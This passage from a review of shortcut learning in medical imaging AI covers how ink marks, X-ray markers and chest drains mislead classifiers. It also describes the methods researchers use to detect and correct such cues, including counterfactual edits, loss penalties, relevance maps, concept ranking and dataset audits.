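| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUC fell by less than 0.05. Every lesion in the marked set had ink, so the ink could raise the scores of many benign moles above the cut-off without changing the ranking much. A test that mixed inked moles with clean melanomas would probably have lowered the AUC far more. The researchers suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, which would make the ink, like a chest drain, a result of an expert's decision.

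Cropped images gave better results than images that had never contained ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have helped by cutting out other distractions or by making the lesion fill more of the picture.

### What an edit can prove

The comparison between marked and unmarked images uses the same network and the same lesions. Apart from small differences between the two photographs of each lesion, only the ink changed, so the ink must have caused the higher scores. A subgroup test can't establish this because it compares different patients. DeGrave and colleagues obtained the same kind of causal evidence by swapping the side markers in COVID-19 images.

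An edit can mislead if it changes more than the researcher intended, as cropping did. It can also produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the model may then fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because a cue is missing. For instance, a black box over a marker adds a new object to the image and still shows where the marker was.

One remedy is to train a new model on edited images, so that they are familiar to it. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports that Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and colleagues did this with 40,561 upper-limb X-rays from Stanford, which radiologists had labelled "normal" or "abnormal". They trained one network on the original X-rays, another on X-rays with black boxes over the text markers that identify the radiographer or the side of the body, and a third on the markers alone.

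The AUCs were 0.844 for the original X-rays, 0.857 with the markers covered and 0.638 for the markers alone. The AUC of 0.638 shows that some markers appeared on abnormal X-rays more often than other markers did. Covering the markers raised the score slightly, but it should have lowered the score if the first network had needed this cue, since all the X-rays came from the same collection. The markers may have led the first network to rely less on better evidence, much as an easy feature did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

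A radiologist inspected heat maps for 500 test images and found that the first network emphasised the markers in 89% of them. The second network, trained with the markers covered, emphasised bones and other anatomy in 91%. The heat maps suggest that the first network relied almost entirely on the markers. The AUCs show that a network could do at least as well without them, but they don't measure how much the first network used the markers, because the two networks were trained separately.

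### Adding disease to a normal X-ray

Researchers can now use image generators to edit the disease shown in an image. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a requested finding to a real chest X-ray. The tool partly obscures the X-ray with random noise, then uses a generator trained on X-rays taken in Boston to rebuild it to match a short request such as "left upper lobe mass". The result is a counterfactual image, in this case the same patient with one more disease. The team tested adding findings but not removing them.

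A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited images between them. They judged 93% realistic, and for the six findings the team later used, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of the images. But the team included no unedited X-rays for comparison, so these figures may be too high.

The team then took X-rays with no reported disease, added one finding at a time, and ran four publicly available models on the edited images. If a model recognises each disease by its own signs, adding a mass should raise its score for a mass and leave its score for a hernia unchanged. All four models also raised their scores for findings the team had not tried to add. Ark+, the least affected overall, raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles when the team added a mass. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use signs of one illness as a shortcut to others, since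 sicker patients tend to have several findings in their reports.

That conclusion is plausible, but many of the edits also seem to have enlarged the heart. The two readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images made for most other findings, and in 92% of those made for edema. A model that raised its score for cardiomegaly was therefore often right. Accidental additions explain the higher hernia scores less well, because the readers saw few unrelated findings besides an enlarged heart. The edits may also have left traces that people can't see but a network can detect.

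### Blurring mammograms for radiologists and networks

To find out whether a model responds to changes in the evidence as experts do, researchers have to show the altered images to experts too. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) had ten radiologists and a set of neural networks assess altered mammograms for cancer in each breast.

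The 720 exams covered 1,440 breasts, of which 62 had a malignant finding, 356 had a benign one and 1,022 had no biopsy. The study therefore doesn't measure agreement with expert labels, but it compares experts with networks more directly than most studies that do.

The team blurred the images with a filter that removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. They chose blurring because they could define exactly what it removes. They argue that moving to another hospital is a more realistic change, but that nobody can say precisely which information changes with it.

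There were nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Each radiologist read each exam only once, at a random level, since having seen one version would have influenced the reading of another. The networks judged every exam at every level. To fill the gaps in the radiologists' results, the team fitted a statistical model to the yes/no answers:

log-odds of answering "cancer" = type of lesion + individual exam + effect of this blur on this type of lesion + reader's own tendency

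The third term measures how much a given blur weakens readers' confidence that a cancer is present, after allowing for difficult exams and for readers who say "yes" more often than others.

Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks less confident and less accurate on microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it hardly affected the radiologists but made the networks worse. Combining the two types of lesion hid this difference, and the radiologists and networks seemed to respond alike.

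A network might do badly on blurred images only because it has never seen any, so the team also trained networks on blurred images. For soft tissue lesions, these networks distinguished cancers about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. Fine detail is therefore mostly unnecessary for finding these lesions, and the original networks did worse on blurred images mainly because the images were unfamiliar. For microcalcifications, retraining helped only slightly, so the blur had removed information the networks needed.

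Makino and colleagues still conclude that networks trained on ordinary mammograms use different features from radiologists to find soft tissue lesions. The retraining result is compatible with this conclusion, because a network that did not use fine detail would have given the same answers after that detail was removed.

Seven radiologists outlined up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams, so that blurring inside or outside these regions could show where the networks were using this detail. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the regions harmed the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the regions did less harm. Much of the detail that affected the networks was therefore outside the areas the radiologists had marked as suspicious.

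Radiologists don't use this detail, but it may not be a shortcut, since a cancer might leave real signs in the surrounding tissue. The pattern held for two network designs, although the exams included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

### Adding the experts' reasons to the loss

Labels leave out experts' reasons, but developers can add these to training in several ways. Experts can mark the region that contains the evidence, or an eye tracker can record where they look. Experts can also label intermediate findings, such as fluid around the lung, and the model must then predict these findings and base its diagnosis on them alone. This makes the diagnosis easier to check, but the model can still use a shortcut to predict the findings. Experts can also correct examples that expose a model's mistakes.

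Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added marked regions to the loss, which has three terms:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. For case n and class k, y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability that the model gives it.
- The second term is the penalty for wrong reasons. A is 1 for each input d, such as a pixel, that an expert has marked as irrelevant to case n, and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities, added over the classes, would change if that input changed slightly. A model that responds strongly to an irrelevant pixel pays for it, even if its answer is right.
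- The third term is the usual penalty on large weights θ.

The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the second and third terms count.

The earlier worked example shows what the second term does. The model there had a weight of 2.20 on the experts' feature and 2.94 on the cue. If an expert marks the cue as irrelevant in every case, λ₁ is 1, and we leave out the third term, the best weight on the cue falls to about 0.12, while the weight on the experts' feature hardly changes. The model now follows the experts' feature whenever the two conflict. Its accuracy is 90% whether or not the cue is informative. Before, it was 95% when the cue was informative and 50% when it was not, so adding the second term lowers agreement on the internal test by five points.

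λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually pick the setting that scores best on an internal test, and the network scores best on that test with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their experiments, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ₁ left the network guessing.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did as well as it had on digits without squares, where it scored 96%.

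The method may not need many annotations. In an artificial dataset with two equally good rules, marking 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included marked images. If nobody knows which evidence is wrong, the team suggests training a series of networks, each penalized for relying on the inputs that earlier ones used. An expert can then choose among them.

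### Marked regions on real X-rays

Medical cues are often harder to isolate than a grey square in a corner, which is easy to mark because it is separate from the digit. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the penalty and several alternatives on chest X-rays into which they had built a misleading correlation.

The first task was to recognise an enlarged heart in images from NIH and a Spanish collection, with labels taken from radiologists' reports. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. The marked region was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture. The second task was to recognise pneumonia. The team correlated pneumonia with the direction of the X-ray beam in training, then reversed the correlation in the test. The marked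 regions were boxes around the signs of disease.

The table compares five training methods. For "scrambled surroundings", the team shuffled the pixels outside the marked region during training. ActDiff adds a penalty if the network's internal response to the full image differs from its response to the scrambled one. GradMask is closely related to the Ross penalty. Overlap measures how well a saliency map of the network's most influential pixels matches the marked region, where 1 is a perfect match.

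| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Some of the methods helped, but on the first task none came close to the 0.93 that an ordinary network scored when trained without the misleading correlation. The corresponding score for pneumonia was 0.76. The team had also tuned every method on images with the correlation reversed, and a developer would rarely have such images.

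Better overlap did not reliably mean better performance. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the model's overlap with the experts' boxes fell. When the team trained on heart images without the misleading correlation, GradMask improved the overlap but hardly changed the AUC, and ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63.

Training with the Ross penalty did worse than ordinary training on the heart task and about the same on pneumonia. The penalty left the overlap unchanged in both tasks, so it failed to redirect the network, and the results are little evidence of whether redirecting it would have helped.

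One likely explanation is that the cue was also inside the marked region. A different machine or beam direction changes the whole image, including the heart and lungs, so a network can rely on the marked region and still use the wrong evidence. The saliency maps may also have misrepresented what the networks used. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and their correlations extreme. In their artificial test, where the cue was a separate box in a corner, better overlap did go with better performance.

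### Learning from where radiologists look

Eye tracking can record which regions experts look at, so no one has to draw them. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) recorded five radiologists and three residents reading the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each. The team blacked out whatever a reader had not looked at and trained networks on the rest. They then replaced the final layer and trained only that layer on ordinary X-rays. The task was to grade lung disease from normal to severe, and each label was the median grade from three or eight other readers.

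Gaze from a single reader raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of a model's positive calls that are correct, by an average of 1.9 points, not a significant gain. Gaze from panels of three to eight readers raised it by 5.3 to 7.5 points. But larger panels also supplied more training images (5,685 from all eight readers, about 700 from one), so the team can't separate the benefit of varied readers from that of more data.

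In external tests, all four panels improved the AUC on a public COVID-19 collection by 1.9 to 4.2 points, but none made a significant difference on X-rays from Boston. The gains also depended on the type of network. Most convolutional networks improved substantially, while a vision transformer, a newer design, got worse on all seven measures.

Radiologists don't all look at the same places. In Kittisut and colleagues' experiment, two readers both viewed only 41% of the area that at least one of them viewed. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), which describes a model pretrained on radiologists' eye movements, compared five radiologists on 41 X-rays. All five spent the most time on the lungs and heart, but their gaze paths correlated only moderately (0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically).

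A gaze record shows where a radiologist looked but not what they concluded. Blacking out the parts of the image the radiologist didn't look at can hide a marker at the edge of the film, but it can't teach a model to ignore a chest drain, because the drain lies in the area that radiologists examine most.

### Correcting examples

With corrected examples, the expert judges what changed in an image as well as where, so this limitation doesn't apply. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to alter each picture until a trained classifier changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the feature named by the label has changed. If it hasn't, the researchers add the altered picture to the training data with its original label and retrain the classifier.

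For example, a classifier for blond hair may learn to rely on gender if nearly all the blond people in its training data are women. When the generator tries to turn a blond woman into someone the classifier calls "not blond", it sometimes produces a blond man. The teacher labels this picture "blond", and it is added to the training data, which had few blond men. This doesn't require anyone to suspect in advance that the classifier relies on gender.

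Bender and colleagues report better results than competing methods on five datasets, including tissue images in which the hospital was a confounder. They also propose replacing the internal test with feedback accuracy, the share of altered pictures in which the teacher agrees that the relevant feature changed. This measure comes closer than ordinary agreement to testing for captured knowledge, because it checks whether the classifier's answer changes for a reason an expert would accept.

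The method requires many judgments, and the team acknowledges that human teachers become impractical when an experiment needs feedback on thousands of images. One of its substitutes is a second model trained on data without the misleading correlation. Results with this teacher show what accurate corrections can achieve, but a developer who had those data could also train the original model on them.

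RoentMod's developers also used edited images for training. They combined 65,315 real NIH X-rays, labeled from reports, with 136,000 synthetic ones. Because an edit could accidentally add findings that weren't requested, they set the label for every other finding to the rate at which their two readers had seen it, rather than marking it absent.

On unseen NIH X-rays, the new model had a higher AUC for all six findings than an existing public model trained only on real NIH images. The largest gain was for edema, from 0.77 to 0.96. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.11 for five findings and fell by 0.01 for lung mass. Some of these gains may not come from the edited images, since the two models' training also differed in other ways. Ark+, which was trained on real X-rays from several hospitals, still had a higher AUC than the new model for most findings on the Spanish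 X-rays, including pneumonia (0.88 against 0.69).

Retraining also removed most of the unwanted response to other diseases. But each edit had added only one finding, so the retrained model now tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

### A correction that doesn't need the experts' reasons

Kina and Petersen improved their pneumothorax network using only a record of which patients had drains. They argue that the network had learned different disease rates for patients with and without drains and adjusted its scores to match. If 75% of the training patients with drains had a pneumothorax and 25% of those without did, a patient whose lungs showed no evidence either way would score 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without one. Kina and Petersen rescaled the scores in each group as if the disease were equally common in both. At a shared rate of 50%, such a patient would score 0.5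 with or without a drain.

The correction raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on the test where the drain and the diagnosis conflicted, without retraining the network. The network must therefore have already learned some real signs of pneumothorax, even though the drain had overridden them. On a second collection, the same correction outperformed an earlier method that relied on marked disease regions.

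In cases where the drain and the diagnosis agreed, however, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, so a developer who looked only at such cases would think the correction had made the model much worse. The correction works only for a cue that someone has already identified, and the hospital has to know whether each new patient has a drain.

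## Inspection of what models respond to

A developer can correct for chest drains, cover a marker or match patients by age only after someone suspects that a model uses these cues. Some of those suspicions came from a radiologist who noticed a pattern in a model's mistakes. Researchers have also built tools that search more systematically for the parts of an image or the concepts that influence a model's answer, or for details of a dataset that could serve as a shortcut.

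### Relevance maps and the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, inspected two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with everyday labels such as horse, car and person. No specialist judgment went into these labels, so the study is evidence about how shortcuts work and how to find them, not about agreement with experts. One classifier was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older type. Both scored highly on the test photographs, including those of horses.

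The team made a relevance map for each photograph, which is a saliency map that divides the model's score among the pixels. The calculation starts with the final score and works backwards through the model. At each step, a unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

relevance of unit i = Σⱼ (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × relevance of j

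Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, with two units contributing 8 and 2. If three-quarters of the first unit's input came from a corner of the picture and the rest from the horse's head, the corner receives 6 and the head receives 2. If the second unit responded only to the head, the head receives another 2. The final map gives 6 to the corner and 4 to the head, which add up to the original 10.

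The maps for the neural network emphasised the horse and its rider. The maps for the Fisher vector model emphasised the lower left corner of some photographs, which contained a source tag (a small copyright notice). About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and the researchers who used the collection had not noticed. When the team cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model became much less likely to answer "horse", while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

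Looking through thousands of maps is slow, so the team automated part of the work. They shrank the maps to a common size, grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, and measured how well separated the groups were to choose which ones a person should inspect. The horse maps fell into four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other signs of a riding event. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the tag explains only part of the model's success.

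Clustering also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the team had padded the edges of pictures that weren't square. In photographs of aeroplanes, the sky usually reached the edge, so the padding was plain blue, and the network had learned to use this blue padding to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers. The team had missed the shortcut when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye.

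### Five skin-cancer classifiers

A relevance map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what matters about them. If it highlights a mole, the model might be responding to the mole's colour, its border or its texture. Two of the researchers who had investigated the COVID-19 detectors, DeGrave and Janizek, worked with dermatologists on a more informative method. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it:

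- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a classifier whose developers had called it "dermatologist-level"
- ModelDerm, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition

The classifiers learned from different collections, and the training data for the two apps is unpublished. The audit therefore compares the classifiers with dermatologists' criteria instead of measuring agreement with one set of labels.

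For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to alter real skin images using only changes that moved the classifier's score in the intended direction. From one photograph, the generator produced a version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which version was which, compared thousands of these counterfactual images. From each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.

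The table shows some of the differences they recorded. "Magnified" images were taken through a dermatoscope, the instrument dermatologists use to examine moles.

| Feature | Dermatologists' use | Classifiers' use |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Suggests melanoma | The same, except ModelDerm on magnified images |
| More colours in the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Usually the same |
| Irregular pigment network | Suggests melanoma | The same for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on magnified images |
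| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Suggests melanoma | The same for some, especially SIIM-ISIC |
| Pinker surrounding skin | No established use | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Not in diagnostic guidelines | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Hair on surrounding skin | No established use | Usually benign in magnified images |
| More deeply grooved surrounding skin | No established use | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

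The classifiers had therefore learned much of what dermatologists look for, as well as several features that they don't consider. A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. For the SIIM-ISIC classifier, they also noted a difference in the pinkness of the surrounding skin in 42% of pairs of magnified images.

Some of the unfamiliar features may be real evidence. Brown spots can indicate age or past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is. A pink tint is harder to justify as evidence because it usually covered the whole image, as a change in lighting or camera settings would. To test the tint's effect, the team shifted the colour of 20,260 images with ordinary software. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores by up to 0.17 on average and raised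 Scanoma's, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions.

That was the only feature the team tested in isolation, because no available tool could reliably alter a feature such as the pigment network without changing others. The counterfactual images show that the combined changes affected the answer, but each pair could differ in several ways. For instance, darker surrounding skin pushed the classifiers towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs, but the team could not tell whether skin tone or dim lighting caused this. How often a feature appeared is also a rough guide to its influence, since the dermatologists could record only what they noticed.

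Scanoma's judgments best matched the dermatologists' on these pairs, although other classifiers were more accurate, so accuracy was a poor guide to which classifier shared the experts' criteria. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant partly because the lesion was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too, which is some evidence that Scanoma had captured expert knowledge. In another false alarm, Scanoma responded to a lack of grooves in the surrounding skin, which a dermatologist would not have treated as a sign of malignancy.

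### Searching through thousands of concepts

Describing thousands of image pairs takes a lot of expert time. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, automated the search by testing up to 20,000 words at once, including medical terms. Their method applies to models that read both images and text, and has four steps:

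1. **Concept labels.** A separate image-text model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each word matches each image. Nobody has to label the images by hand.
2. **Concept directions.** The model under audit represents each image as a long list of numbers. For each word, the researchers fit a linear formula that predicts OpenCLIP's scores from those numbers. The formula's weights define a direction, and moving along it makes the representation more like that of an image matching the word.
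3. **Sensitivity.** The researchers calculate how much the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" would change if the representation moved slightly in that direction, and average this over all the images.
4. **Significance.** They repeat the process on resampled sets of images and keep only words with a consistent effect. With 20,000 words, a result must have a p-value below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025, to count.

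In symbols, the sensitivity of concept k is:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ (gradient of the answer's score for image i) · (direction of concept k)

A concept can correlate with a model's answers even if the model does not use it, so the simpler method of checking correlations can mislead. Suppose a model bases its answers only on the lungs, and an auditor tests it at a hospital where a marker happens to accompany pneumonia. The marker will still correlate with the model's answers.

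The team tested whether their method avoids this mistake by training models on pictures of simple shapes. They planted a cue in 10% of the positive training pictures and 90% of the negative ones, so the models learned to treat it as a sign of "negative". They then reversed the correlation in the audit pictures, putting the cue in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. Across 60 trials, Visual Concept Ranking correctly identified the direction of the cue's effect 92% of the time. A correlational method was right 18% of the time, far worse than guessing, because it followed the reversed correlation in the audit pictures. When the audit pictures resembled the training pictures, however, the correlational method did slightly better.

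A test of Visual Concept Ranking compared its scores with the measured effects of eight pairs of features, such as red versus green or one object versus many. The correlation was above 0.6 for six pairs, but the method didn't work for the two pairs based on position, left versus right and top versus bottom. Relevance maps are better suited to positional cues.

The names of the concepts can also be misleading. In skin images, two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The researchers found dermatologists' ink marks in the images that best matched these concepts. They then added purple dots to computer-generated pictures of plain skin. On darker skin, the dots made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an openly available model, more likely to answer "malignant" with or without solved examples in the prompt. On lighter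 skin, they had this effect only without examples. A model can therefore depend on a shortcut with one prompt and not with another, although this test was somewhat artificial because the pictures contained no lesions.

The team also asked a related model, OpenFlamingo-4B, whether 400 chest X-rays from Stanford were normal or abnormal. One of the concepts that most influenced its answers was "wiring", and the X-rays that best matched it showed pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, because the devices reflect a doctor's earlier judgment, much as chest drains do. That is likely, but the team didn't confirm it by adding wires to X-rays or removing them. The question was also vague enough that a person might reasonably call an X-ray with a pacemaker abnormal.

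Because the method needs access to a model's internal numbers, outsiders can't use it on commercial models that they reach only through an interface. The open models in the study are much smaller than today's leading systems, so the findings may not apply to them.

### Probing a model layer by layer

Researchers can also look for the stage at which a cue enters a model's calculations. Pedersen and colleagues did this with MedCLIP, the image-text model whose drain results were hard to interpret. They attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of its image network. They used report-based labels to train each probe to predict a disease from the information available at its depth. They then measured each probe's confidence, meaning how far its predicted probability was from 0.5.

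They were following up an experiment in which Boland and colleagues planted cues in training images. A cue spread across the whole image, such as noise, affected confidence in the early layers, while a small object, such as a red square, affected it in the later layers. A chest drain is like the red square, and the noise pattern of a particular X-ray machine is like the planted noise.

For pneumothorax on the ChestX-ray14 images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks, then rose. Among patients without pneumothorax, it rose more for those with drains than for those without. This fits the prediction for a localised cue, but it is weak evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains. Confidence also rose in the late blocks for patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, so the depth at which it rises can't by itself separate the cue from the disease. High confidence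 also doesn't show which answer the model favours, because a probability far from 0.5 could be a confident "yes" or a confident "no".

On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, confidence in pneumothorax rose much earlier, at the third block, which could indicate a difference between X-ray machines. But the test set included only four positive cases from one of the two makes of machine, and images from that make also carried an "R" marker. The team concluded that they couldn't tell from the curves whether the cue was diffuse or localised.

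A layer probe shows what information is available to a model, but the model may not use all of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three models to test more directly what a model uses: the model under audit, one that learns the same task from balanced data, and one that predicts a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The method divides each image into regions and ranks them by their influence on each model. If the audited model relies on the sex predictor's most influential regions more than the balanced model does, it may be using sex as a shortcut.

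This method works even when people can't see the cue. The team tested it on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, and the results tracked how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in training. But someone has to name the attribute first, and two models can rely on the same region for different reasons.

### Auditing the data before training

Some shortcuts can be predicted from a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) describes G-AUDIT, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An attribute can be a dangerous shortcut only if it reveals something about the label and a network can recover it from the image. G-AUDIT measures the first property, called utility, and the second, called detectability,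 for each recorded attribute, such as age or the year a picture was taken.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes/no cue that matches the label 95% of the time, like the one in the earlier worked example, leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so its utility is 0.71. A cue that matches 63% of the time has a utility of about 0.05.

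To measure detectability, the team trains a network to predict the attribute and calculates the mutual information between the network's predictions and the true values. If the disease changes the image, they train separate networks on sick and healthy patients, because a single network could recognise the disease and guess the attribute from that.

The team applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, using its recorded diagnoses grouped into malignant and benign.

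| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes have nothing to do with the patient. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, and a network could recover an image's original height even after the team had resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about the diagnosis in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would not have helped a model diagnose these images.

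The team estimated how much a cue with a utility of only 0.05 could harm a model's performance. They added an artificial mark with about the same utility to the images, trained models on them, and tested the models on images where the mark always contradicted the diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and a real cue would seldom be wrong every time.

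In intensive care records labeled by whether the patient died, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing measurement, like a chest drain, can result from a decision by the staff.

An earlier version of the tool, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly imperceptible planted cues when its developers checked it against hundreds of trained models. But both versions, like matching, can assess only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that their tool would have detected the chest-drain problem automatically, but ChestX-ray14 had no drain labels for it to use. ICT&amp;Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that one of the two clinics that supplied a collection of skin images often photographed lesions beside a ruler. The 2025 paper's list of attributes doesn't include rulers,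 so the tool could at most have pointed to the clinic, and a person would have had to notice the rulers.

The tool also can't determine whether an attribute is legitimate evidence. A real sign of disease could score high, which is why the team says an expert must review the results. A high score means only that a model could use the attribute, and any particular model may not.

### How inspection misses shortcuts and raises false alarms

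Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how well explanations reveal a known shortcut. They planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital tag appeared on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

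The team confirmed which models relied on a cue by adding the cue to images that a model had placed in another class. A model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class linked with that cue. It counted as "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every cue. The team then compared the two kinds of model using saliency maps, concept scores and lists of the most influential training images.

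Saliency maps and concept scores revealed a visible cue when the person checking knew what it was and chose images that contained it. They worked less well for the blur. When the team used only images without the cue, as a person who didn't know about it might, no method conclusively distinguished the two kinds of model.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had found a cue that nobody suspected, but under more favourable conditions. The source tag was in a fifth of the horse photographs, always near the edge, and their clustering covered all of those photographs. A cue that is absent from the audited images or has no consistent location would be much harder to find this way.

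Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which a saliency map highlighted a cue the model did not rely on. This is another reason to be cautious about the heat maps that emphasised text markers on upper-limb X-rays.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only the model's answers. No type of explanation effectively revealed shortcuts to people who had not been warned about them. Among people who had been warned, only the concept scores were effective, and only when the shortcut was a visible cue. The audit of the five classifiers suggests that dermatologists looking at skin images might do better, but the dermatologists in that audit compared altered images, which show what changed as well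 as where.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanations and makes the more optimistic argument that some types of explanation may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that saliency maps may lead people to overestimate a model through confirmation bias. A doctor who sees the lung highlighted may assume that the model detected disease there, when it actually detected a chest drain. Comparing the maps with expert-marked regions doesn't solve this, since Viviano and colleagues found that better overlap did not reliably mean better performance.

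Requiring several methods to agree reduces false alarms but can miss weak shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 automatic shortcut detectors on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these false alarms but would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected.

Adebayo and colleagues knew which of their models relied on the tag only because they had added it to images and counted how often the model's answer changed. The same kind of test confirmed the influence of the source tag on the Ferrari, the pink tint and the purple dots. The wires in the chest X-rays have not yet been tested this way, so their influence remains a well-founded suspicion. Inspection can turn up a possible cause that nobody had thought of, but only an intervention can confirm that the model's answer depends on it.

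## Records and trials of systems used in hospitals

Chest drains, ink marks and pacemaker wires appear in medical images because a doctor has already acted. Electronic health records contain many more of these traces. Clinicians order a blood test because they suspect an infection, start an antibiotic because they think an infection is likely, or mark a scan as urgent. Each step goes into the record, where a model can use it to repeat a judgment that someone has already made. Images can reveal such decisions too. Badgeley and colleagues predicted from hip X-rays which ones doctors had marked as a priority (AUC 0.79).

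Most models of health records predict what happens to a patient, such as death or sepsis, so their labels don't come from experts, but their inputs include experts' judgments. A model can predict the outcome well just by reproducing the doctors' judgments, in which case its predictions give them no new information.

### The timing of laboratory tests

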